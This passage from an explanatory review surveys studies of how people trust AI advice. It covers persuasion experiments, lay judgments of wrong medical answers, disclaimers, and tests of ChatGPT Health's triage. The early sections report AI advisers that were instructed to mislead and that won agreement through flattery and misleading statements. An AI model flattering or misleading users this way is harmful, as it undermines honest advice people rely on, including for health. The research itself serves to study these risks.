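The assistant's record also mattered for hints. With feedback, 25% of people followed hints from a source that had always been right, compared with 6% for a source that had always been wrong. People apparently learned to take the assistant's choice into account according to how often it had been correct. This kind of learning doesn't require rapport with the assistant, though the record mattered somewhat more in conversation on a secondary measure, the change in people's confidence.

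The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers, using GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5. Of the 386 American adults from Prolific, whose average age was 37, 123 acted as advisers. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. These participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's answer 65% of the time. Those figures cover all five conversations, including those where the adviser and the participant agreed from the start. On the last question, where they always disagreed, the group results work out to about 71% for AI and 48% for humans.

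The human advisers were ordinary participants, not experts, and they had to defend whichever answer they were given. That answer contradicted their own original answer 48% of the time. Their typical message had 56 characters, compared with 237 for the AI, and they used mathematical arguments in 13% of conversations, while the AI did so in 59%. A doctor or an experienced customer service agent would have had much more to offer.

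The results also don't show that people prefer advice because it comes from a machine. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Of those with an AI adviser, 94% guessed correctly. But about half of those with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, and they were about as likely to be persuaded as the rest.

People followed the advice of an AI that had always been right at a rate of 90%, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the corresponding rates of 51% and 45% were too close to show a difference. Errors reduced trust in the AI more than trust in people, a pattern that resembles algorithm aversion. But trust in the AI was higher when neither had made errors, and people followed an AI that had been wrong half the time about as often as a person who had always been right.

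### Flattery and resistance

Jones and colleagues used an AI model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations to find out what made the advisers persuasive. They first compared its labels with those of human raters on a smaller set. Flattery had the most consistent link with success. When an assistant complimented the participant in its opening message, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this is the difference between a 60% chance and about a 79% chance.

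The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. An assistant might compliment people who already seem ready to agree. Looking only at opening messages and allowing for what the participant had written first reduces this problem but does not remove it. Flattery also can't be the main reason people followed AI advice. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%, yet GPT-5 was highly persuasive.

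Assistants also succeeded more often when they made misleading statements, although the human raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading. Assistants failed more often when they said something like "I see why you'd think that, but", possibly because they said it to people who were already resisting.

People who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were more likely to resist the assistant. A person one standard deviation above average on this trait was about 4 percentage points less likely to give way. That effect was small next to the 46-point gap between good and bad records when people had feedback. People who said they had studied physics, logic or probability got more of the original questions right in those subjects, but they were no better at resisting the assistant. Both findings come from questionnaires.

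### How far the results carry

None of the questions in these experiments were about symptoms, job applicants or refunds. The researchers chose questions that people find hard, whereas a patient may know more about their own body than a student knows about helium balloons. The participants in the first three experiments were all students at one university. The fourth experiment used a broader group of adults but always gave them feedback, so the finding that people fail to learn without feedback comes only from students.

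The results are limited further because the assistants were told to mislead. A company's chatbot may get a refund policy wrong, but it hasn't been told to win the argument at any cost. Participants also had no reward for being right. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, provide evidence on both points. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Their AI model had no instructions to mislead but got almost every question wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

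In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask it. The second experiment replaced the live model with stored wrong answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%. So people will follow wrong advice even if the system has no instructions to deceive them. However, the questions were unusually hard for AI, and some newer models correctly answered most of the ones the researchers tried.

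In the later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so anyone less than 50% sure of an answer was better off declining. In the first experiment with payments, people with access to AI got 17% of the questions right if they were paid and 10% if they were not, partly because those who were paid asked for its advice less often. People without AI did better, with 33% and 28%. In the next experiment, the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question, but those with AI still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but we can't tell from 10-cent payments how they would behave when their health is at risk.

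A different kind of experiment also supports the importance of feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw how confident an AI was in its answer, judged whether the answer was right and immediately found out whether it was. Their judgments improved over repeated trials, even when the researchers reversed the signal so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. People can evidently correct for a misleading system if they learn of its errors quickly and often enough.

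Ordinary users seldom get feedback like that. Jones and colleagues point out that it may come late or never, and that other causes may obscure it. Their participants got four clear verdicts in one session, and the worst assistant was wrong every time. A real assistant's errors are scattered among many correct answers, sometimes weeks apart, and the user may not connect a bad outcome with a particular piece of advice.

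Whether people learn of an error also depends on what they were advised to do. If a chatbot wrongly promises a customer a refund, the customer finds out when the company rejects the claim. But a customer who is wrongly told that no refund is available may never apply, and so may never discover the mistake.

A recruiter who hires a poor candidate on software's recommendation may notice the mistake after a few months, though bad management or bad luck could also explain the poor performance. A good candidate whom the software ranks too low gets no chance to prove the ranking wrong, and can't tell from a single rejection that it was mistaken.

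If a chatbot sends a patient to the emergency department unnecessarily, the patient may learn the same day that nothing is wrong. A patient who is wrongly reassured doesn't see a doctor, at least at first, and the advice will seem right if the patient recovers. If the symptoms get worse, the patient may discover the mistake only after the delay has done harm, and may still blame the illness rather than the advice. Personal experience could therefore teach people that chatbots are too cautious, even if the same chatbots also miss emergencies. Patients who stay at home can judge the advice only by reading it until their symptoms change.

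## Whether lay readers can spot wrong medical answers

A patient reading a chatbot's answer at home often has little to check it against except a sense of what is plausible. Two studies tested this sense by showing people good and bad medical answers, and their results seem to conflict. In one, readers rated AI answers that doctors had doubts about as highly as answers written by doctors. In the other, readers rated wrong answers far below right ones, although a sizeable minority believed each wrong answer.

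### Answers that doctors had doubts about

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025, but the researchers used GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

Four practising doctors judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, replying "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high-accuracy if no more than two doctors said "maybe" and none said "no" (56% of answers). It counted as low-accuracy if most said "maybe" or "no" (44%). The researchers then chose 30 answers of each kind, added 30 answers by HealthTap's doctors, and ran three experiments with about 100 people each. Each participant read ten questions with one answer apiece.

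In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, no better than chance. They were about as confident when they guessed wrong as when they guessed right. In the second experiment, participants rated the answers without knowing the source. This experiment matters more because readers who can't tell who wrote an answer may still notice that it is wrong.

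| Readers' judgment | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

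Readers rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and rated the low-accuracy AI answers about the same as the doctors'. The differences in the last two rows were small enough to be due to chance.

The doctors' answers were not a demanding standard. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that doctors tend to post on such forums voluntarily and may not have given their best or most thorough answers. Some of the examples in the paper have typing errors, and much of one answer repeats the patient's question before recommending seeing a doctor. Readers also found the doctors' answers harder to understand.

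Comparing the two kinds of AI answer avoids that problem. Readers called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid and 87% of the low-accuracy ones, which on its face suggests they could hardly tell good answers from bad.

However, some of the "low-accuracy" answers may not have been bad. An answer that got three "maybes" and one "yes" fell into that group even though no doctor had called it wrong. The four doctors also knew they were rating AI answers. When six other doctors rated AI and human answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four, knowing the source, rated the AI answers much lower than the human ones. Readers who accepted a low-accuracy answer may therefore sometimes have been right.

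In one of the paper's examples, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". Someone who has never heard of the condition lacks the medical knowledge to choose between these answers, and GPT-3's sounds suitably cautious.

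*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (MIT Media Lab) claims more in its published abstract than its data support. The abstract says that participants showed a high tendency to follow potentially harmful advice and to seek unnecessary medical attention. But the doctors rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and strength, not harm. Readers were also not significantly more inclined to seek medical attention after a low-accuracy answer than after the others, and seeing a doctor after a poor answer may be the best thing to do.

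### Answers that were wrong by design

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) surveyed 115 adults in August 2025, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland. Participants read 15 short chatbot exchanges, three on each of five health problems. Ten of the chatbot's answers were right and five were wrong. The researchers had the AI service Genspark write all of them, including the deliberate errors. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate whether each answer was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, whether they would follow the advice and whether they would seek a second opinion.

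Wrong answers scored 2.0 points lower than right ones on trust, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.1 points. Even so, some people believed every wrong answer.

| Wrong answer about | Called it accurate | Neutral | Called it inaccurate | Willingness to follow (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.5% | 2.44 |
| Child with high fever | 17.4% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 2.54 |
| Rash | 21.7% | 20.0% | 58.3% | 2.87 |
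| Chest pain | 27.0% | 31.3% | 41.7% | 3.75 |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 35.7% | 22.6% | 41.7% | 3.71 |

On average, participants called the wrong answers accurate 23% of the time and the right answers accurate 75% of the time. The difference is about 53 percentage points, compared with 8 in Shekar's study. Participants called right answers inaccurate 14% of the time on average, and 30% of the time for one of the right answers about the feverish child.

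Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's study spotted the wrong answer about heartburn most often, and they were more likely to believe the wrong answer about chest pain than the one about a rash. These results only partly fit the researchers' suggestion that people spot false reassurance more easily when it concerns chest pain or a child's fever, which they know to be dangerous, than when it concerns a rash or heartburn.

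The wording of the answers may explain the difference more than the illness does. The heartburn answer told the user to "just ignore it" and that "Heartburn is never dangerous", a claim so absolute that readers could distrust it without medical training. The headache answer began "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration" and recommended rest and water, as a friend might. But the survey had only one wrong answer for each health problem, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effect of the illness.

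The study has other weaknesses, most of which Denecke and Gabarron acknowledge. They judged the answers' accuracy themselves, using standard medical knowledge, and no clinician checked their judgments. They also didn't vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently. For example, only one of the five wrong answers, the crude one about heartburn, had a disclaimer.

All participants saw the exchanges in the same order, so they may have become more suspicious over time. If the numbering of the exchanges reflects that order, each wrong answer came between two right answers to the same problem, so participants could compare them, unlike a patient with only one answer on a phone. For example, someone who had just read that chest pain could be a heart attack would then see a different answer to the same complaint. Participants could also go back and change their ratings.

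### How both results can be true

The two studies gave readers different tasks. Denecke and Gabarron's survey used deliberate, sometimes blatant errors and let readers compare answers to the same question. The experiments by Shekar and colleagues used errors that occurred in GPT-3's answers, some of them debatable even among doctors, and gave each reader unrelated questions. One study also allowed a neutral response, while the other required a yes or no. Readers might well reject a claim that something is "never dangerous" and still accept a plausible mistake about lung surgery.

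Both results make sense if readers judge answers by how plausible they sound, which is only sometimes a good guide to whether they are true. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) tested something close to this in a preregistered experiment, publishing their plan before collecting data. In July 2025, they showed 1,502 US adults advice about cholesterol and chest discomfort. All of the advice was meant to be accurate, but only half the participants saw versions that matched common expectations.

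For chest discomfort, the expected advice was to go to the emergency room. The surprising advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely. Across the chest discomfort and cholesterol topics, people rated the credibility of the expected advice 3.46 out of 5 and the surprising advice 3.12. The gap was 0.48 points for chest discomfort and 0.20 for cholesterol.

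People therefore rated accurate advice lower because it surprised them, which is a form of underreliance. The same habit would protect them from a wrong answer that sounds odd but not from one that sounds sensible. Some extra suspicion may be reasonable with chest discomfort, because a reader can't verify that a heart attack is unlikely, and wrongly staying at home could do far more harm than an unnecessary hospital trip.

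### Whether it helps to know the source

In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly labelled answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, so many of the labels were false. The labels made little difference to most ratings. But participants found high-accuracy AI answers more trustworthy when they were labelled "doctor" than when they were labelled "AI" or "doctor assisted by AI". The researchers found no such effect for low-accuracy answers.

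The experiment is too small to establish that a doctor's name raises trust only in good answers. The 100 participants each rated ten answers, spread across nine combinations of label and answer type, so each combination got only about 110 ratings. An effect that is statistically significant for one kind of answer but not for another may still be the same size for both.

Landrum and colleagues, using a much larger sample, found that a human label raised credibility whether or not the advice was surprising. Advice said to come from a nurse scored 3.53 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for an "AI nurse" supposedly trained on medical data. Describing the AI as a medical specialist gave it no overall advantage. The researchers removed anyone who couldn't correctly name the source, so the figures describe people who had noticed the label, which real users may not do.

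The same label can also affect people differently. To measure scepticism of medicine, Landrum and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed, for example, that home remedies are often better than a doctor's prescription. More sceptical participants tended to think the AI nurse was more competent, although the correlation was weak at 0.18. There was no such link for ChatGPT. If the pattern holds outside the experiment, some of the people most inclined to accept a medical AI's answer would also be the least inclined to check it with a doctor.

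### Tone, health literacy and experience

Cautious wording did not make the chatbot sound less confident in Denecke and Gabarron's survey. Right answers written to sound confident averaged 5.4 out of 7 for how confident the chatbot seemed, and those written to sound tentative averaged 5.3. The researchers didn't check beforehand that people could hear the difference, so the hedges may have been too faint to notice. Two AI models summarized the participants' comments, and no human checked the summaries. According to one model's summary, some participants did write that words like "probably" and "maybe" lowered their confidence in an answer.

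Accuracy made more difference to how confident the chatbot sounded. Participants rated the confidence of wrong answers at about 4, whether the wording was confident or tentative, and that of right answers at between 4.8 and 5.8. Statements may have sounded more confident to participants who already agreed with them.

Among the wrong answers, the two tentative ones were the most persuasive. Participants' willingness to follow them averaged 3.7, compared with 2.6 for the three confident ones. Five answers about five different illnesses can't establish a pattern, but hedging could plausibly make a wrong answer more believable. Readers can reject the claim that heartburn is never dangerous if they can think of one exception, whereas "probably just eye strain" allows for exceptions and so may be harder to fault.

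Neither participants' confidence in understanding health information nor their age made a significant difference to how much they trusted the answers. People who had never asked a chatbot for medical advice trusted the answers about a quarter of a point more than those who had, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Knowledge and experience may still help people find errors. Denecke and Gabarron tested whether people with more of either trusted the answers more overall, not whether they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants also rated their own health literacy, and 95% said they were at least somewhat confident.

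### What disclaimers do

Denecke and Gabarron found no consistent link between disclaimers and whether people would seek a second opinion. Among the seven answers with a disclaimer, the share who would seek one ranged from 50% for a correct answer about a rash to 89% for the wrong answer about heartburn. The wrong answer about chest pain had no disclaimer, yet 88% would have sought a second opinion. People seem to have responded more to the symptom and the advice than to the disclaimer. The disclaimers also varied in wording and strength, so the survey can't show the effect of having one.

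*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults. Of these, 116 saw only the standard notice "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat window. The other 384 first went through a series of cards that each described a risk, gave an example of a flawed health conversation and explained the flaw. They couldn't skip ahead for five seconds and had to rate each card's importance. Everyone then read the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2.

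The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. Cards about health-specific risks lowered it more than cards about the general risks of language models. Explaining how the models produce errors had no clear additional effect. None of the cards made people more confident about deciding when to use AI for health. Average confidence was slightly lower with cards (3.85) than without (3.97), but the difference could be due to chance.

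Participants' comments suggest why. Many concluded they should be careful and check important information, but rarely said what they would check or how. One wrote that some of the example answers had seemed fine "before it was pointed out what was wrong with them". Others dismissed the warnings because the examples were worse than anything their own chatbot had told them.

Zhou and colleagues see the cards as a way to correct excessive trust, but the experiment did not test whether trust was too high to begin with. Participants never had to sort right answers from wrong ones, so the cards could have made them warier of good answers as well as bad. Excessive trust is more plausible among people who know little about AI. Among participants who saw only the standard notice, those who did worst on two knowledge questions trusted AI most and felt surest about when to use it. The cards lowered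 trust most among low scorers, while only high scorers became more confident about when to rely on AI. These comparisons between groups were exploratory.

The experiment also didn't test whether the standard notice works, because every participant saw a warning. A far more intrusive warning, which few companies would impose on their users, reduced trust by less than half a point on a five-point scale.

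AI models now rarely include warnings in their medical answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, compared with 0.97% in 2025. For questions about medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The paper recommends putting a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapting it to the severity of the case. The experiments give little reason to think generic disclaimers would help readers find errors, but a warning to call an ambulance for chest pain could be useful because it tells people what to do.

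### Intentions, actions and harm

Participants in all of these experiments judged invented cases or other people's, so they could only say whether they intended to follow the advice. Fear, pain, cost or the time of night could make a real patient act differently, whether more or less safely.

People who believe a wrong answer do not always intend to act on it alone. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, 31 people called the wrong answer about chest pain accurate, but all but 14 of the 115 participants said they would seek a second opinion. At least 17 of the 31 must therefore have said they would seek one. For the headache answer, the same calculation gives at least 11 of 41. However, a second opinion may come too late if the symptoms are urgent.

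Research on health chatbots in general has this limitation. Wang, RW and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, reviewed 286 studies available by July 2025 and distinguished four kinds of evidence, each closer to real use than the one before:

1. Researchers rate a chatbot's answers.
2. People report their attitudes, intentions or past use.
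3. People use a chatbot as the researchers direct.
4. Records or direct observation show what people did on their own.

Most of the evidence was of the first two kinds. Only 149 of the studies had people as participants, while the rest used people only to rate answers or didn't involve them. About half of those 149 studies had fewer than 100 participants. The experiments on wrong answers and disclaimers described above rely on what people report, so they can show that readers are susceptible to mistakes but not how often patients act on them.

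In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) came closer to real decisions by interviewing 48 people in China about symptoms they had actually had. The interviewees described using AI to judge how serious a problem was, decide whether to see a doctor and look after themselves in the meantime. Many said it also helped them prepare questions and understand what the doctor told them.

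In a follow-up survey of 546 people, those who rated the AI's explanations more highly also tended to say it helped them judge their symptoms sensibly. Both answers were opinions that nobody checked against a diagnosis. Ding and Wang surveyed only people who had seen a health professional in the past six months. They therefore missed anyone who had avoided doctors for that whole period because a chatbot reassured them, and a study of delayed care would need to include those people.

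None of these researchers measured whether wrong advice delayed treatment or made anyone sicker. Zhou and colleagues cite reports linking chatbots to suicides, but a link doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the death. Those cases also involve people in a mental health crisis, which is a different problem from misreading advice about a headache. Individual cases can show that serious harm is possible, but estimating how common it is would also require a count of the people who asked similar questions and came to no harm.

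To measure delayed care, researchers would have to record when symptoms began, what the chatbot advised, when the person saw a doctor and what the doctor found. They would also need a comparison group without a chatbot, because many people put off seeing a doctor anyway, and a chatbot may persuade some of them to go sooner.

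## Where ChatGPT Health misjudged urgency, and whether users could know

The people in those experiments read answers from an old model or errors that the researchers had requested. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) instead tested a real product in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026, and the researchers, at Mount Sinai in New York, started testing it two days later. They checked whether it would send people to care as quickly as their symptoms required. They report that it recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of emergencies, but this figure is easy to misread.

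### How doctors set the correct answer

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only the symptoms and medical history, while the other added findings such as blood tests and oxygen levels. They varied four details in each of the 60 cases: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the message included a remark from someone such as a friend, and whether it mentioned an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. This made 16 variants of each case and produced 960 responses. Every message asked ChatGPT Health to explain its answer, choose one of four levels of urgency and state its confidence as a percentage.

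Three doctors on the research team independently decided the correct level for each case, using medical guidelines. Their agreement scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They settled on one level in half the cases, and the main results come from these 30. In the rest, they considered two neighbouring levels reasonable, and either counted as right.

| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Correct responses |
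|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health judged urgency well in intermediate cases but badly in emergencies and non-urgent cases. In 33 of the 64 emergency responses, it underestimated the urgency and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In 83 of the 128 non-urgent responses, it overestimated the urgency, usually by one level, but never sent any of those patients to the emergency department.

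Most of the overtriage happened when the message contained no test results. ChatGPT Health overtriaged non-urgent cases in 61 of 64 responses without results and 22 of 64 with them. In one case, a man had a three-day sore throat. When the message included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, ChatGPT Health always told him to stay at home. Without those results, it told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 responses. The researchers counted this as an error, but a doctor without those results might also have wanted to see him. People asking from home rarely have such results, so they can expect such cautious advice often.

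### Two illnesses behind the emergency figure

The four emergency cases came from only two scenarios, each in two versions. The scenarios were a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood.

| Emergency | Undertriaged, symptoms only | Undertriaged, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

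Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The 52% error rate is an average of two very different rates, 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis, so including a third illness could have raised or lowered it a lot.

The researchers later tried four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the undertriage rate to 17%. Both rates depend on which illnesses the researchers chose, so neither is the true rate. According to the published *Peer Review File*, they ran the extra cases on January 27, more than two weeks after the main test, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

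One of the journal's reviewers concluded from the extra cases that ChatGPT Health handled emergencies better than the paper suggested. The reviewer also objected to treating 960 responses as 960 tests, since changing details like the patient's race usually didn't change the answer. The usual margin of error for 33 errors in 64 trials, about 12 percentage points either way, applies only if the trials are independent. These weren't, because the researchers asked about the same two illnesses 32 times each.

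### The warning sign in the asthma case

The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who was wheezing and had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with test results, his oxygen was slightly low and his blood carbon dioxide was slightly high. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast enough to push their carbon dioxide below normal, so a high level can mean they are tiring and may soon be unable to breathe adequately.

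ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but wrote that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". It recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Ramaswamy and colleagues think that the system recognizes emergencies with classic symptoms but does less well when the danger is how an illness will progress. They told the reviewers that it seemed to be waiting for the emergency to become undeniable. The ketoacidosis errors were similar. ChatGPT Health correctly named the condition but called it "early" or "mild" and, in five responses, did not send the patient to the emergency department. The explanation is plausible, but two illnesses are too few to establish it.

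This kind of error is harder for a patient to catch than a false statement, because the answer included the warning sign along with true observations that seemed to count against it. To object, the patient would have to know that someone who can talk in full sentences may still be in danger.

The confidence score averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. When the researchers compared responses to the same case, the score did not predict which were right.

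### Reassuring friends and a missing crisis banner

Some messages included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", while others included a false alarm. In the borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation four times as often with a remark (32 of 240 responses) as without one (8 of 240). The paper's odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that compares variants of the same case, not from these raw counts.

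The effect was also less one-sided than the paper's summary suggests. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within what the doctors considered acceptable, and remarks had no significant effect in the clear cases. Still, a parent who mentions that a grandparent thinks it's nothing has no reason to expect that this could change the medical advice.

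The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but they had too few errors to rule one out. For race, the results were consistent with an undertriage rate anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

ChatGPT Health's crisis banner links to a suicide prevention lifeline. In one scenario, a patient with suicidal thoughts had thought of a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the scenario included no test results and in none of the 16 when it included normal results, although the results were irrelevant to the danger. The researchers then wrote five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts. Across all seven scenarios, each with two versions, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had.

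Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this possibly the most serious failure in the study, because people cannot learn when to rely on an unpredictable safeguard. Someone who has seen the banner once might also take its absence to mean that their situation is less serious.

### Whether the format caused the errors

Unlike ordinary use, the test required ChatGPT Health to choose one letter, use only the information in the message and answer even if it would normally have asked a question first. In March 2026, researchers in Australia replied that this format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures. They have since narrowed that claim. Their revised paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), describes two experiments whose results support opposite conclusions.

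The first study used 17 new scenarios. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 trials when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Google models showed the same pattern, while two Anthropic models were right every time in both formats. On this evidence, having to choose a letter seemed to cause the failures.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the original 60 cases to six models. They varied whether the message kept its original wording or sounded like a patient's, and whether the model chose a letter or wrote freely. Two of the six models then assigned each written answer to one of the four levels.

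| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84% | 21% |

This time, free text produced more undertriage, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance. But the written answers were often better than their scores. For the asthma patient without test results, the models typically advised going to urgent care or the emergency department within hours. The scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the AI judges put this advice in the less urgent category.

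About 60% of the written answers also depended on something the patient still had to check or report. For example, the advice might be to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was above a certain level. In real use, the patient could take the reading and write back, but neither research team tested such a conversation.

The reply undermines the 52% as an estimate of how often users with emergencies get bad advice, but it doesn't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. The Australian researchers couldn't use ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. They gave other models only one of the 16 variants of the original ketoacidosis case with test results, and ChatGPT Health's five errors on that case were all in the other 15. The reply also doesn't affect the crisis banner finding, because the banner appeared in some cases and not others under essentially the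 same instructions.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues partly reproduced the asthma result. When the patient described only symptoms, the six models mostly recommended something less urgent than immediate emergency care, in every format. It is less certain that this was a mistake. The doctor who checked a sample of the answers thought this patient could appropriately see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, whereas the three doctors in the original study had chosen the emergency department. Patients can hardly be expected to recognize an error when doctors disagree about whether it is one.

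### Psychiatric emergencies

A larger test found far less undertriage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) ran its main trials in late March 2026 on 112 invented cases, including psychosis, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It used four urgency levels much like those in the ChatGPT Health test. The chatbots undertriaged the case in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies, or 5.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the same cases and chatbots recur throughout.

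Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. Accuracy was lowest, at 20%, for people who needed an assessment within a week, which is nearly the reverse of ChatGPT Health's pattern. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies also tended to overstate urgency the most. This suggests that the chatbots differed mainly in how readily they judged a case urgent, and the researchers' further analysis supports that.

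The researchers also asked the chatbots for a one-sentence recommendation instead of a choice among the four categories. The chatbots then recognized 96% of emergencies, compared with 94% before, so the format made little difference to this result.

The 23 misses resemble the asthma case. The chatbots often identified that someone was deteriorating badly but advised waiting a day or two because the person had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent. They rated their confidence as high in all 23 misses, but they also did so in 96% of all their answers, so the rating is nearly useless as a warning.

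These results are probably better than real users would get. AI models wrote the cases and the messages, which contained all the relevant facts and typically ran to more than 550 words, longer than many people would write in a crisis. The researchers tested the underlying models rather than the apps people use. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which has its own health chatbot and paid for the doctors' ratings. In those ratings, any two clinicians judging the same case agreed only 63% of the time, so the correct level of urgency can be uncertain.

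Other tests suggest that undertriage depends on the product as well as the test format. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the ChatGPT Health cases to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*. According to Weilnhammer and colleagues, OpenEvidence undertriaged 12.5% of the emergencies, and none when the message included test results. Because the benchmark was the same, the test format can't fully explain why ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52%.

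Chatbots other than ChatGPT Health also have trouble responding to crises. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, researchers judged 12 of 30 crisis responses complete for ChatGPT, 8 of 30 for Google's Gemini and 4 of 30 for the Chinese chatbot Doubao.

### What OpenAI has said and changed

OpenAI disputed the ChatGPT Health study, which a spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports that OpenAI also said it designed the tool for continuing conversations in which people can add details. The conditional answers in the Australian experiments give this some support, but OpenAI would need to show that such conversations lead to the right level of care.

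OpenAI has changed the product since the January test, when ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and said it was better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care. The company had doctors compare the model's answers with those of other doctors, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The reviewers found that the model missed warning signs or failed to refer someone to care less often than the other doctors did.

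OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that the health features were opening to adult users in the United States. People who connect their medical records can now let ChatGPT use them in any conversation. In the earlier trial, people with access to the separate health area, the tool that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, still had more than 70% of their health conversations outside it. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can still make mistakes.

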